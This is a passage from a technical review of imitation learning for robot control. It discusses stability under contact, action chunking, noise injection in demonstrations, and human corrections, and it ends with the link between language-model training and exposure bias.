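Derivative matching and eigenvalue penalties both use derivatives, but contact can make the dynamics jump. Suppose a robot lowers a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The peg's sideways offset follows the lane equation with g = 0.9, and the expert keeps it at zero. If the offset is below 2 mm at the rim, the peg drops 30 mm into the hole. Otherwise it stops on the rim. Two runs that reach the rim with offsets of 1.99 and 2.01 mm end 30 mm apart, which is 1,500 times the 0.02 mm gap between them at the rim. This ratio grows without limit as the two offsets approach 2 mm from opposite sides, so no constant C can satisfy the definition of incremental stability.

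The theorems of Pfrommer and colleagues can still apply here, because they need stability only for disturbances up to some limit. Mistakes below 0.2 mm per step cannot push the expert's loop to the rim. To guarantee that the clone also stays off the rim, the bound of 8κ·e requires an action error below 0.025 mm in the expert's states, an accurate slope and little curvature. An expert who feels for the hole by sliding the peg along the rim leaves no such margin. That expert may also change its action abruptly on contact, and derivatives on one side of a jump give no information about the other side.

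If every demonstration passes through the centre, the eigenvalue penalty is zero wherever the rim lies, because the loop is stable at zero offset. In the model-free version, any object the robot touches belongs to the environment. A small Δx can then cause a large Δy at contact, which the bound assumes does not happen.

The experiments nevertheless included contacts between the simulated robots' feet and the ground, and between the paddle and the puck. Stability terms can therefore help in tasks that violate the proofs' assumptions, although the guarantees do not apply there.

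### Later penalties and the problem of images

Several later methods penalise the policy's derivatives without considering the robot's dynamics. The simplest shrink all derivatives, which makes the policy less sensitive to every change in its input. In the lane example, this pushes k towards zero and removes the feedback that corrects an offset. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that such penalties often did worse than plain cloning. On a real robot arm with no irrelevant objects in its input, one such penalty reduced average success over three tasks from 73 to 25 per cent.

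Christie and colleagues' own method, InneR, penalises inconsistency instead. It groups states in which the policy responds to similar changes, then discourages responses to changes that the rest of the group ignores. With three irrelevant objects added to the input, average success was 57 per cent with InneR and 18 per cent with plain cloning. Without them, the two methods were about equal. InneR makes a policy more selective about which changes it responds to, but it does not test whether the closed loop is stable. It also made training five to six and a half times slower in tests, so the researchers have not tried it on image inputs.

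*Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) applies contraction to the process that generates each action. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce an action, and the method encourages nearby denoising paths to move closer together. This reduces errors in generating the action, but the robot's motion can still be unstable.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have tested derivative matching or a closed-loop eigenvalue penalty on a large vision-based robot policy. *RobustVLA* (2025) comes closest. It penalises the sensitivity of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. But it applies the penalty during reinforcement learning after the initial training, and it penalises the size of the sensitivity rather than the eigenvalues of the closed loop.

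One obstacle is scale, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so a policy with seven action values has more than a million first derivatives at every state. Mehta and colleagues tested Stable-BC on images of only 21 by 21 pixels, which a separate network compressed to ten numbers. Stable-BC reached the goal more accurately than plain cloning, but the images showed only the location of a fixed goal, and the robot received its own position separately. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, every deviation of the arm changes the image, so the feedback passes through Δy, which the model-free condition does not bound.

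## Executing several actions between observations

The methods described so far choose one action at each step. Most robot policies cloned since 2023 instead predict an action chunk, a sequence of actions from a single observation, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives another observation. Until then, the robot acts in open loop and cannot correct a mistake. Executing several actions this way tends to raise the success rate, although control engineers usually warn against it.

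The prediction length is the number of actions in a chunk. The execution length, ℓ, is the number that the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. For example, a policy might predict 16 actions, execute eight and discard the rest. If ℓ is 1, the policy plans ahead but still responds to every new observation.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) traces the current practice to two systems that appeared at about the same time in 2023. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), by Zhao and colleagues, controlled a pair of low-cost robot arms. Diffusion Policy, by Chi and colleagues, applied the denoising process described earlier to whole chunks. Earlier systems had also predicted several actions, but typically executed only the first. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal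 and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems now act for as long as half a second to a second without a new observation. As the execution length increases, success usually rises at first and then falls.

### How a disturbance dies out inside a chunk

The banked road from the discussion of incremental stability shows how acting without new observations can help. The offset d follows d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t) + u(t), and a clone that steers with u = 0.2·d makes any offset grow by 10 per cent a step.

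Now let the clone predict a chunk of actions that fade by a fifth each step: 0.2·d₀, 0.16·d₀, 0.128·d₀ and so on, where d₀ is the offset at the last observation. The same policy would produce this sequence in a model where its own loop shrank every offset by a fifth per step. If the van executes ℓ of these actions, its offset at the next observation is

(3·0.9^ℓ − 2·0.8^ℓ)·d₀.

| Steps between observations | Change in offset per chunk | Offset after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
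|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | 13,781 |
| 5 | × 1.12 | 9.0 |
| 10 | × 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 20 | × 0.34 | 0.005 |

The clone still steers the wrong way, but it repeats the mistake less often, which gives the banked road time to remove the offset. Eight steps between observations are enough to make the loop stable. Predicting more actions does not help by itself, because a clone that predicts 20 actions and executes only one before observing again is still in the top row.

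Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the real dynamics are incrementally stable without feedback, with gain C and decay rate ρ. They also assume that each chunk contains the actions some L-Lipschitz policy would take in a simulated model, where the closed loop is stable with the same C and ρ. The model need not resemble the real dynamics, and the policy need not resemble the expert's.

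A rough version of the threshold follows from comparing two runs that are a distance D apart at the start of a chunk. In the simulated model the runs draw together, so the actions planned for k steps after the observation differ by at most L·C·ρ^k·D. In the real system, the original gap shrinks to at most C·ρ^ℓ·D by the end of the chunk, and the effect of each action difference fades over the steps that remain. Adding these contributions gives

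gap at the next observation ≤ (C·ρ^ℓ + L·C²·ℓ·ρ^(ℓ−1))·D.

If the chunk is long enough, the factor in brackets is below 1, so the gap shrinks from one observation to the next. For L = 1, the shortest such chunks are as follows.

| Gain C | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 52 |
| 4 | 9 | 29 | 68 |
| 8 | 11 | 36 | 83 |

Doubling the gain adds only a few steps, because the threshold is logarithmic. In the theorem, ℓ must exceed

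log(a polynomial in L and C) / log(1/ρ),

and the clone's loop then has a decay rate of √ρ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chunks can be short. That depends on ρ, however, since the divisor is close to zero when disturbances fade slowly. The 52 steps for C = 2 and ρ = 0.9 are far more than the eight to 20 actions per chunk in the experiments below. The rough formula does overstate the need: on the banked road, it asks for 13 steps where eight are enough.

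Once the clone's loop is stable, its error on the expert's runs bounds its error in execution. In the theorem, the sum of squared deviations over a run, with each step's contribution capped at 1, is at most a constant times the summed squared error on the expert's runs, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. Chunks therefore avoid a lower bound by Simchowitz and colleagues, under which the error of policies that react to every new state can grow exponentially even in stable dynamics. The theorem does not establish whether a trained network's chunks satisfy the second assumption. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stability term in the loss could enforce it, or that the network's architecture might favour it.

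### Hanging a tool, and a runner that falls

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used the tool-hang task from robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The arm must fit a hook into a stand and then hang a tool on it. Their expert was a deterministic neural network that read the full state of the simulation, and the clones learned from 100 of its runs. The clones differed only in their prediction length, and Zhang and colleagues ran each one with several execution lengths.

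Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while predicting longer chunks had only a small effect that did not last. The expert had no memory and the clone had access to the same state, so hidden information or human habits are unlikely to explain the improvement. The result fits the theorem, although the experiment did not measure C or ρ.

The theory also predicts that chunks should fail when the dynamics are not stable without feedback. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has such dynamics, and executing chunks there severely degraded performance.

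### Stability from a lower-level controller

The difference between the two tasks lies partly in what an action means. In tool-hang, each action is a position for the robot's hand, and the arm's built-in controller acts roughly like a damped spring. If two runs receive the same position commands, the commands cancel out of the difference e between them, which leaves

mass × acceleration of e = −stiffness × e − damping × velocity of e.

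The difference therefore shrinks toward zero whatever the commands are, as long as each one is a fixed position. If each command is instead a displacement from the hand's current position, a hand that is a centimetre off stays a centimetre off. The spring also acts only on the arm, so it cannot put back an object the arm has knocked away.

Some systems have no such controller, or need one suited to the motion. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), by Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, therefore has the policy imitate stabilising controllers instead of raw actions. Each element of a chunk contains a planned action ū, a planned state x̄ and a gain matrix K, and the robot applies

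u = ū + K·(x − x̄).

The policy still observes the state only once per chunk, but the low-level feedback corrects the action at every step. In the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), an offset from the plan grows about sixfold over ten raw actions. With a feedback gain of −0.3 at each step, the offset instead shrinks to about a third of its original size. Demonstrations do not contain these gains, so the method computes them from a model of the dynamics around each demonstration.

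### Measuring what happens to an error

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested whether simulated robot tasks have the stability that the theorem assumes. It covered twelve tasks from robomimic and two similar suites, MimicGen and RoboCasa, and used the following procedure at each selected state.

1. The simulator replays a recorded sequence of actions.
2. It replays the sequence eight more times, each time adding a small random error to the movement part of the first action. The typical size of this error matches the trained policy's own prediction error.
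3. A straight line, fitted to the logarithm of the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, gives the rate at which the gap grows or shrinks.

The slope of the line corresponds to log ρ. Goyal calls a state stable or unstable only if the slope implies at least a halving or doubling over the measurement window and is clearly distinguishable from zero. All other states are unresolved. The table gives the range across tasks in each suite, as a percentage of the states tested along demonstrations.

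| Suite and window | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| robomimic, 24 steps | 0–2.9 | 67–82 | 15–31 |
| robomimic, 8 steps | 0–1.5 | 30–38 | 61–70 |
| MimicGen, 24 steps | 0.3–5.5 | 69–82 | 18–30 |
| MimicGen, 8 steps | 0.4–6.2 | 25–54 | 40–75 |
| RoboCasa, 24 steps | 0.1–2.5 | 92–96 | 3–7 |
| RoboCasa, 8 steps | 0.8–3.4 | 14–23 | 74–85 |

Stable states are rare in both windows. The share of unstable states depends heavily on the window because the gap typically widens during the first few steps and then levels off, and a short window covers mainly the widening.

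Most states are unresolved over 24 steps, but this is not evidence against stability, since a state with a decay rate of 0.98 would also be unresolved. Stability that weak would be of little use in the theorem, however, because with C = 2 and L = 1 the rough formula would require chunks of about 360 steps.

Tool-hang, which Zhang and colleagues used to support their theory, had the highest median growth rate of the four robomimic tasks. At that rate, an error nearly doubles over 24 steps. If the measurement is right, open-loop stability cannot easily explain why chunks help on this task.

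Goyal also let the trained policy replan at every step after the error, using the same random draws in the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The error rarely shrank. Out of hundreds or more states per task, only 3 to 88 could confidently be called stable, and there were almost none where the error grew during blind execution but shrank under replanning. This agrees with the earlier point that copying a stable expert does not ensure that the clone's loop is stable.

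The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and all three suites run on the same simulation software. Each test follows one error for at most 24 steps, so it does not show how errors from successive chunks combine. The definition of incremental stability also allows a gap to grow by the factor C before it shrinks, so a short test can end before the gap starts to shrink.

The levelling off could also come from how the task encodes actions. If actions are displacements from the current position, one wrong displacement shifts all later positions by about the same amount, which would produce a rise followed by a plateau. Repeating the test with absolute position commands would show whether the missing stability comes from the task itself or from this encoding.

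### Pauses and delays

Other explanations concern the demonstrator. An expert is Markovian if its choice of action depends only on the current state. People are not Markovian, because they remember what they have just done. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer, where the demonstrators pause at the handle for several steps before pulling. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, so a clone given only the current image cannot determine how long it has waited. It learns to wait with some probability and otherwise to move. A chunk can contain both the entire pause and the pull.

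In a test on Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the image from ten steps before an action predicted that action best. If the demonstrators were Markovian, the current image should have predicted it at least as well as any earlier one.

This suggested using a delayed policy to separate the use of old observations from acting in open loop. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on the observation from a fixed number of steps ago. The table compares success rates (%) on Libero and robomimic tasks at the best chunk length and the best delay.

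| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool-hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better, so these gains do not require the robot to commit to a sequence. Memory does not fully explain them either, since across the 90 tasks the benefit of chunks had little correlation with how much better old observations predicted the demonstrator's actions. Chunks sometimes helped a great deal even where the current image predicted those actions just as well.

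Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the remaining benefit to smaller compounding error. When a clone starts from the expert's state, it has usually strayed less at earlier steps than at later ones, so an old observation is closer to the training data. They assume smooth, deterministic dynamics in which a step need not shrink the gap between the clone's state and the expert's. In the worst case, a policy that uses the current state can then amplify its training error by about 2^T over a horizon of T steps. With chunks of length k, or a delay of k, the bound is of order (k+1)^(T/k). For T = 20 and k = 10, the factor is about a million for the policy that uses the current state and 121 with chunks or a delay. Unlike the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, this bound does not assume stability, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon if k stays fixed.

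The two theories agree on the banked road. Under a delayed version of the clone, the dynamics become

d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t) + 0.2·0.8^k·d(t−k),

which is stable for a delay of four steps or more. Acting on old information removes the instability there even though the van receives a new action at every step.

On the tool-hang task, a policy with a fixed delay did much worse than one that executed chunks. Lazzati and colleagues explain the gap by comparing a chunking policy to an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. During training, the network learns to predict each action separately from each of several earlier observations. A chunking policy uses all of these relationships in turn, whereas a policy with a fixed delay uses only one. Choosing the delay at random at every step restored most of the lost success.

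That result supports the ensemble explanation, but another result on the same task fits it less well. Averaging the predictions from different delays, as ensembles normally do, reached only 42.2 per cent. On most of the other tasks, averaging came close to matching chunks.

### Memory as a substitute for chunks

Zeng and colleagues argue that executing many actions between observations mainly makes up for a policy's short memory. Many cloned policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames, so at each new observation they may switch to another motion that seems reasonable but does not fit the one already under way. Longer execution gives them fewer chances to switch.

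The main test, FurnitureSimOneLeg, is a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. All policies saw two frames and predicted 15 actions. With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the execution length increased. With a scripted expert that used only the current and previous states, executing one action at a time worked best. When the script was given hidden behaviour, such as waits of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts at alignment, success again rose and then fell. In three other tasks, executing one action at a time also worked best when a Markovian expert's demonstrations replaced the human ones.

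Compounding error had an effect when data were scarce. The best execution length was four with 100 demonstrations from the Markovian script and one with 200 or more. Adding data beyond 200 demonstrations made little difference.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error directly with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert should take over. Starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations, they marked where each failed run needed help and recorded the expert's correction from there. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections. If compounding error were the main reason that executing many actions between observations helps, these corrections should have shifted the best number of actions towards one.

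For the expert with hidden behaviour, there was no noticeable shift. The policies made fewer basic errors, such as missed insertions, but still repeated the alignment motion without moving on. For the Markovian expert, there was a slight shift towards shorter execution. The test does not cleanly separate the two causes, because the expert with hidden behaviour also supplied the corrections, which may have reinforced the ambiguity. It also covered only one task and five execution lengths.

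A longer memory had a clearer effect. With human demonstrations, increasing the context from two frames to 16 or 20 reduced the best execution length from six actions to one or two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden behaviour, policies with a long memory and short execution length reached 93.2 per cent success, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy that saw two frames.

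On physical robots, the best success rate for tipping a single pill out of a bottle rose from 75 per cent with two frames of history and eight actions per observation to 90 per cent with eight frames and two actions. For sliding a paper slip into a small bag, the rates were 80 and 85 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the differences could be due to chance. In both tasks, the best rate was lower with twelve frames than with eight, perhaps because a longer history needs more training data.

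### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Chunks can stabilise a clone when the dynamics are stable, preserve a demonstrator's pauses, and combine predictions from several observations. Zhang and colleagues do not rule out a role for memory. Their theorem also does not imply that a policy acting on every observation must fail, so it is compatible with the success of such policies when the expert is Markovian and there is enough data.

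The amount of data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues find a larger role for compounding error than Zeng and colleagues do. The Libero tasks had 50 demonstrations each, while most experiments with longer memory used at least 200.

Researchers disagree about whether the robot has to act in open loop. Zhang and colleagues call open-loop execution the key to the benefit, but delayed policies achieved most of the benefit on Libero while choosing an action at every step. This result is consistent with their theorem, which gives one sufficient way to stabilise a clone and does not rule out others.

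The tool-hang results are harder to reconcile. Zeng and colleagues question whether the expert in that experiment was effectively Markovian, since it succeeded in only about 70 per cent of runs and the training data may have included only those successes. But a deterministic expert that reads the full state chooses the same action in a given state whether or not the run later succeeds, so selecting successful runs would not make its actions depend on history. They also suggest that 100 demonstrations were too few, which is more plausible because their own Markovian clones also performed better with longer execution when trained on that amount of data.

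Scarce data would explain why compounding error was large in that experiment, but not why chunks reduced it. In the theorem, chunks reduce the error because the dynamics are stable, but Goyal rarely found stable dynamics on the same task. The bound by Lazzati and colleagues could explain the reduction without stability, because predicting from older observations can reduce error growth even where disturbances persist. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by measuring C and ρ on tool-hang and comparing chunks with delays, using the same deterministic expert and more demonstrations.

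## Demonstrations that show recovery from errors

The theory of chunking assumes that the dynamics are stable without feedback. When they are not, as in HalfCheetah, a result proved by Simchowitz and colleagues applies: no algorithm that learns only from the expert's own runs can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Avoiding that growth then requires changing the demonstrations.

Ordinary demonstrations can lack coverage. In reinforcement learning theory, a dataset covers a policy if it contains enough examples of the states that the policy visits. By this standard, an expert's own runs cover the expert perfectly. Continuous control needs more, because a clone is almost never in exactly the same state as the expert. Here, coverage means that the data include the expert's responses to deviations in the directions in which errors grow.

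### What a flawless run leaves out

The pair of linear systems by Simchowitz and colleagues, which become unstable when their experts are exchanged, shows how a perfect log can lack this information. For one setting of its parameter, the first system is

new x₁ = 1.4·x₁ + 0.6·x₂ + u₁, new x₂ = −0.6·x₁ + 0.2·x₂ + u₂,

and the second is

new x₁ = −0.9·x₁ + 0.6·x₂ + u₁, new x₂ = 0.2·x₂ + u₂.

Each expert sets its own system's x₁ to zero in one step and shrinks x₂ to a fifth of its value. If a demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at zero and both experts choose u₁ = −0.6·x₂ and u₂ = 0, so the two logs are identical.

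A clone that fits this log must still have some response when x₁ is not zero. If it adds a·x₁ to u₁, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9 in the second. The first system is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value stabilises both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15 per cent a step in either system, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also let some runs start in a region where the expert's action is hard to learn, and the clone's small mistakes there push x₁ away from zero.

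A stable expert also removes the variety that comes from different starting positions. If a vehicle starts up to ten centimetres off its line and the expert reduces the offset by a tenth at each step, the offset is at most about half a millimetre after 50 steps. A long demonstration therefore contains fewer examples of correction when the expert is better at correcting deviations.

### When the expert's runs are spread out

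Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at every step after the first. The system must be stable under the expert's control, but its dynamics alone may be unstable.

States are "spread out" if they meet two conditions. First, they must have a probability density p whose logarithm is Lipschitz with constant L inside some convex, bounded region. Second, the chance q that a state lies outside this region, or close to its edge, must be small. The first condition means that moving a distance r within the region changes the density by at most a factor of e^(L·r). Within a distance of 1/L from any state in the region, the density is therefore at least 37 per cent of its value at that state, as long as the region extends that far. A clone with a low average error must then be accurate in most of the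 neighbouring states that a small mistake could lead to.

Let E be the clone's on-expert error, summed over the run, with the root mean square taken at each step. If E is small enough, and in particular at most 1/L, the theorem gives

execution error ≤ c·d·T·(C/(1−ρ))²·(E + √q),

where d is the number of state variables, C and ρ are the stability constants of the expert's loop, and c depends on d and on limits on the size and curvature of the policies. Growth is linear in the horizon, but the other factors can be large. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the squared term alone is 400, and c is itself proportional to d.

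Ordinary demonstrations may not meet the condition. In the shrinking-offset example, the states crowd together, so L rises steeply and the permitted on-expert error falls. If an expert holds the state at a single point, the state distribution has no density. Simchowitz and colleagues note that adding random noise to the actions can spread the states enough, provided the actions can move the state in every direction.

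### Noise in the command, none in the label

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that collects all the data before any training begins.

1. In a share α of the runs, the expert acts undisturbed.
2. In the remaining runs, the expert issues a command at each step, the computer adds a random vector of length at most σ, and the robot executes the sum.
3. The log records the state and the expert's command without the noise.
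4. Ordinary behaviour cloning fits a policy to all the runs together.

In the lane example, suppose the expert steers with u = −0.1·d and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 cm. The van then typically strays 1.3 cm from the centre, and each recorded command is exactly −0.1 times the current offset. Unlike the undisturbed runs, these data determine the clone's response k.

The log must record the action the expert chose, not the noisy action that was executed, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 cm, more than four times the typical correction of 0.13 cm. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of label on HalfCheetah with σ = 1, which changes each of the six joint commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the clean labels improved performance, whereas training on the noisy labels was catastrophic.

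The procedure also removes one of Pomerleau's objections to deliberate swerving, because the computer does the swerving and the log contains only the driver's corrections. His other objection, that swerving in traffic is dangerous, still applies.

### Where the noise takes the system

Random noise might seem a wasteful way to explore a system with many state variables. Zhang and colleagues show why it is more efficient than it looks by linearising the expert's loop. Let δ(t) be a small deviation from an undisturbed expert run, and let w(t) be a disturbance added to the expert's action. Then

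δ(t+1) ≈ (A_t + B_t·K_t)·δ(t) + B_t·w(t),

where A_t and B_t are the derivatives of the next state with respect to the state and the action, and K_t is the derivative of the expert's action with respect to the state. The injected noise enters through w. A clone's mistakes enter the system in the same way, so the noise pushes the state in the directions in which the mistakes would push it.

The controllability Gramian measures how far these pushes carry:

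W_t = Σ Φ(t,s)·B_s·B_sᵀ·Φ(t,s)ᵀ, summed over all steps s before t.

Here Φ(t,s) is the product of the matrices A + BK for the steps between s and t, so it maps a disturbance at step s to its effect at step t. If the noise has variance σ² in every action direction, the covariance of the deviation is about σ²·W_t. Disturbances accumulate along eigenvectors of W_t with large eigenvalues, while along those with small eigenvalues they die out quickly or hardly move the state in the first place.

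The vehicle from the section on incremental stability, whose heading error feeds into its offset, illustrates this. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 acts only on the heading, the Gramian predicts typical heading errors of about 0.012 and typical offsets of about 0.034. The logged deviations are therefore largest in the offset, which is also where a clone's steering mistakes would have the largest effect.

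Classical methods for identifying an unknown system usually require persistent excitation, meaning noise that moves the system in every direction. Imitation does not need it, because if the actions cannot affect some part of the state, the clone's mistakes cannot affect it either, at least to first order. In a nonlinear system, a deviation of size r can spread into other directions, but only by an amount of order r², which Zhang and colleagues show is harmless when r is small.

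Together, the clean and noisy runs show the learner what the expert does on its usual route and how its action changes nearby. Pfrommer and colleagues took the same slope information from the expert's derivatives, but here it comes from recorded actions and is concentrated in the directions where the learner needs it.

### The bound, and the need for clean runs

The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues uses equal numbers of clean and noisy runs. It assumes a stable expert loop, smooth dynamics and smooth policies, and a noise level σ below a threshold that depends on this smoothness. Let D be the sum of squared deviations in states and actions over a run, with each step's contribution capped at 1. Let E_mix be the clone's summed squared error on the mixed data. Then

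D ≤ constant·(T/σ²)·E_mix.

The constant does not depend on the horizon. Below the threshold, more noise tightens the bound, and doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter of its size. Earlier analyses suggested reducing the noise as the clone improves.

Under a mild extra condition, which excludes errors that are usually tiny but occasionally huge, the bound improves to

D ≤ constant·E_clean + constant·(T/σ⁴)·E_mix²,

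where E_clean is the error on undisturbed expert runs. For T = 300, σ = 0.5 and errors of 0.0001, and with all constants set to 1, the first bound is 0.12 and the second about 0.00015. Because E_mix is squared, the term that contains the horizon soon becomes negligible as the clone improves. This suggests that the learner needs enough noisy runs to make the clone's loop stable, after which further noisy runs add little. On HalfCheetah, the share of clean runs indeed made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

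If the learner collects only noisy runs, some error can remain no matter how many it collects. Consider the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where x and u are vectors and the expert chooses u = −x. Without noise, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, every state after the first equals the latest noise vector. If that vector always has length σ, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the noisy runs stay at distance σ from zero after the start. Noise drawn uniformly from a ball has almost the same effect when there are many action variables. With 20, only about one draw in a million is shorter than half the maximum length.

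A clone can therefore match the expert in every noisy run and still act differently near zero. The smoothness assumption limits this difference to order M·σ², where M is the largest curvature allowed. Without noise, the clone goes to zero and takes the wrong action there, with a squared error of order M²·σ⁴. A single run without noise would have revealed this difference.

### Shaped noise, plain noise and DAgger

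Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, had earlier proposed noise that imitates the clone's own mistakes. After each round of demonstrations, the method trains a clone and compares its actions with the expert's in the recorded states. If v is the difference at one step, the average of v·vᵀ is a matrix Σ̂ that describes which mistakes are common and which occur together. The next round uses Gaussian noise with covariance

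Σ = α·Σ̂ / (T·tr Σ̂),

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and α here stands for a guess at the final clone's summed squared error. The guess is necessary because the right noise depends on a clone that does not exist until the data are complete.

The supporting theory bounds the difference between the clone's total error on the noisy demonstrations and its total error when it runs. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the totals over T steps differ by at most T·√(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions of runs are. The totals can never differ by more than T, so the bound is informative only when D_KL is below 2. It also doesn't take the dynamics into account, so it can't be used to tell which deviations will grow.

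Laskey and colleagues remark that noise brings no benefit if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. That holds in the limit of zero error, but in the pair of systems above, a learner that could represent either expert would still amplify any remaining error.

In tests on Humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's total reward during data collection by only 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned 80 per cent less than the expert. DART also needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. Four people then used DART to teach a Toyota robot to push objects aside and grasp a target, and DART performed 62 per cent better on average than plain cloning.

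Zhang and colleagues compared their unshaped noise with DAgger and DART on runs of 300 steps. They trained five clones for each setting and tested each clone on 100 runs. DAgger and DART split the same number of demonstrations into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, noise levels ranged from 0, which is plain cloning, to 1. Sufficiently strong noise clearly improved on plain cloning and did about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, with noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, unshaped noise was the most reliable method. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker results to poor early clones and DART's to over-aggressive shaping.

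These results suggest that a designer need not know the clone's mistakes in advance. They do not make interaction redundant, and Zhang and colleagues do not settle how much it adds. Finding a good noise level may itself require test runs. Small disturbances also stay close to the expert's route, so they would probably not have put Mario up against an obstacle, as DAgger did.

Adding noise can also help where action chunking already does. On the tool-hang task with 50 demonstrations, adding noise of size 0.05 in half the runs improved success. With long chunks, however, noise can hurt performance. The expert reacts to each disturbance as it happens, but the clone must predict the whole chunk in advance, so it cannot predict these reactions.

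### People and fragile machines

The theory assumes that noise moves the robot without changing the expert's policy. Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people. A person who feels the controls become unreliable may slow down or correct too strongly, and the clone learns that behaviour. The method also requires separating the command from the noise. This is simple in remote control, where the computer adds the noise after the command, but harder when a person guides the arm by hand, because the arm's motion combines the two.

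Laskey and colleagues argue that demonstrating with injected noise is still less tiring for people than labelling the states a clone visits for DAgger, because the robot stays close to what the person intended.

Hardware limits how much noise can be added. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues set the highest noise level for Humanoid so that about a fifth of the possible data was lost to falls. A real humanoid could break in such falls. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

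Tasks that require precise contact limit the noise even further. In the peg example, noise of up to 0.2 mm per step keeps the peg away from the rim, but reducing the noise from 2 mm to 0.2 mm makes the factor 1/σ² a hundred times larger. Demonstrations with such small noise also never show how to recover once the peg has landed on the rim, so someone has to demonstrate that recovery deliberately.

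### Corrections on real robots

Recent work on robot arms mostly collects such recoveries by running the cloned policy and having a person step in when it fails. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compared these interventions with additional full demonstrations on seven manipulation tasks, including sorting plants and taking a peg assembly apart. After two rounds, the policies trained with interventions had a higher overall success rate than both the initial policy and the one trained on more full demonstrations.

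The method automatically returns control to the policy once the state and the policy's proposed action resemble the demonstrations again. With this rule, average success was higher than when the operator chose when to return control, and the added recordings were about 74 per cent shorter than the additional full demonstrations. That reduction is in recorded control data, not in the operator's total time with the robot.

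The value of an intervention also depends on what the person demonstrates. Usually, they take over and continue the task from wherever the robot has ended up. In *RaC* (2025), which uses a two-armed robot, the person first brings the robot back to a familiar state and then continues the task. The first step demonstrates how to move from an unfamiliar state back towards the expert's route, which a flawless run doesn't show. The paper presents this as a way to gain more performance from each additional hour of data.

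A sudden takeover can produce misleading data. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) points out that the person taking over no longer knows what the policy was about to do, and that the recording may include movements nobody intended. The paper's method instead keeps the policy running while the person pushes on a handle attached to the end of the arm. A second policy learns these small corrections and adds them to the first policy's actions. The method discourages large corrections, which could take the arm into another unfamiliar state.

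Researchers also differ on how much of a corrected run to keep. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compares training on complete corrected runs with training on the interventions alone. The drift result for noisy data is one reason to keep some undisturbed behaviour in the training set, although it concerns random noise rather than human corrections.

In *AutoIntervene*, interventions helped more than additional full demonstrations, which supports the idea that coverage can matter more than the amount of data. The result is weaker evidence about stability, because interventions also add examples of the hardest parts of a task, which could raise the success rate even if small deviations still grow. Separating the two effects would require disturbing the robot before and after the extra training and measuring how quickly the deviations fade.

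## Language models that read their own output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It reads the prompt and everything it has written so far, gives each possible next token a probability, draws one and appends it to the text. In the first stage of training, the model reads text from people or other models and learns to predict each token from the original text before it, usually by minimising the log loss. This is behaviour cloning. The expert is whatever produced the training text, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics are

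s(t+1) = s(t) with a(t) appended.

In training, the model continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own. Researchers call the resulting covariate shift exposure bias. For a student model that learns from a teacher model, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it as

(disagreement with the teacher on the student's text) − (disagreement with the teacher on the teacher's text),

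where disagreement is the average divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

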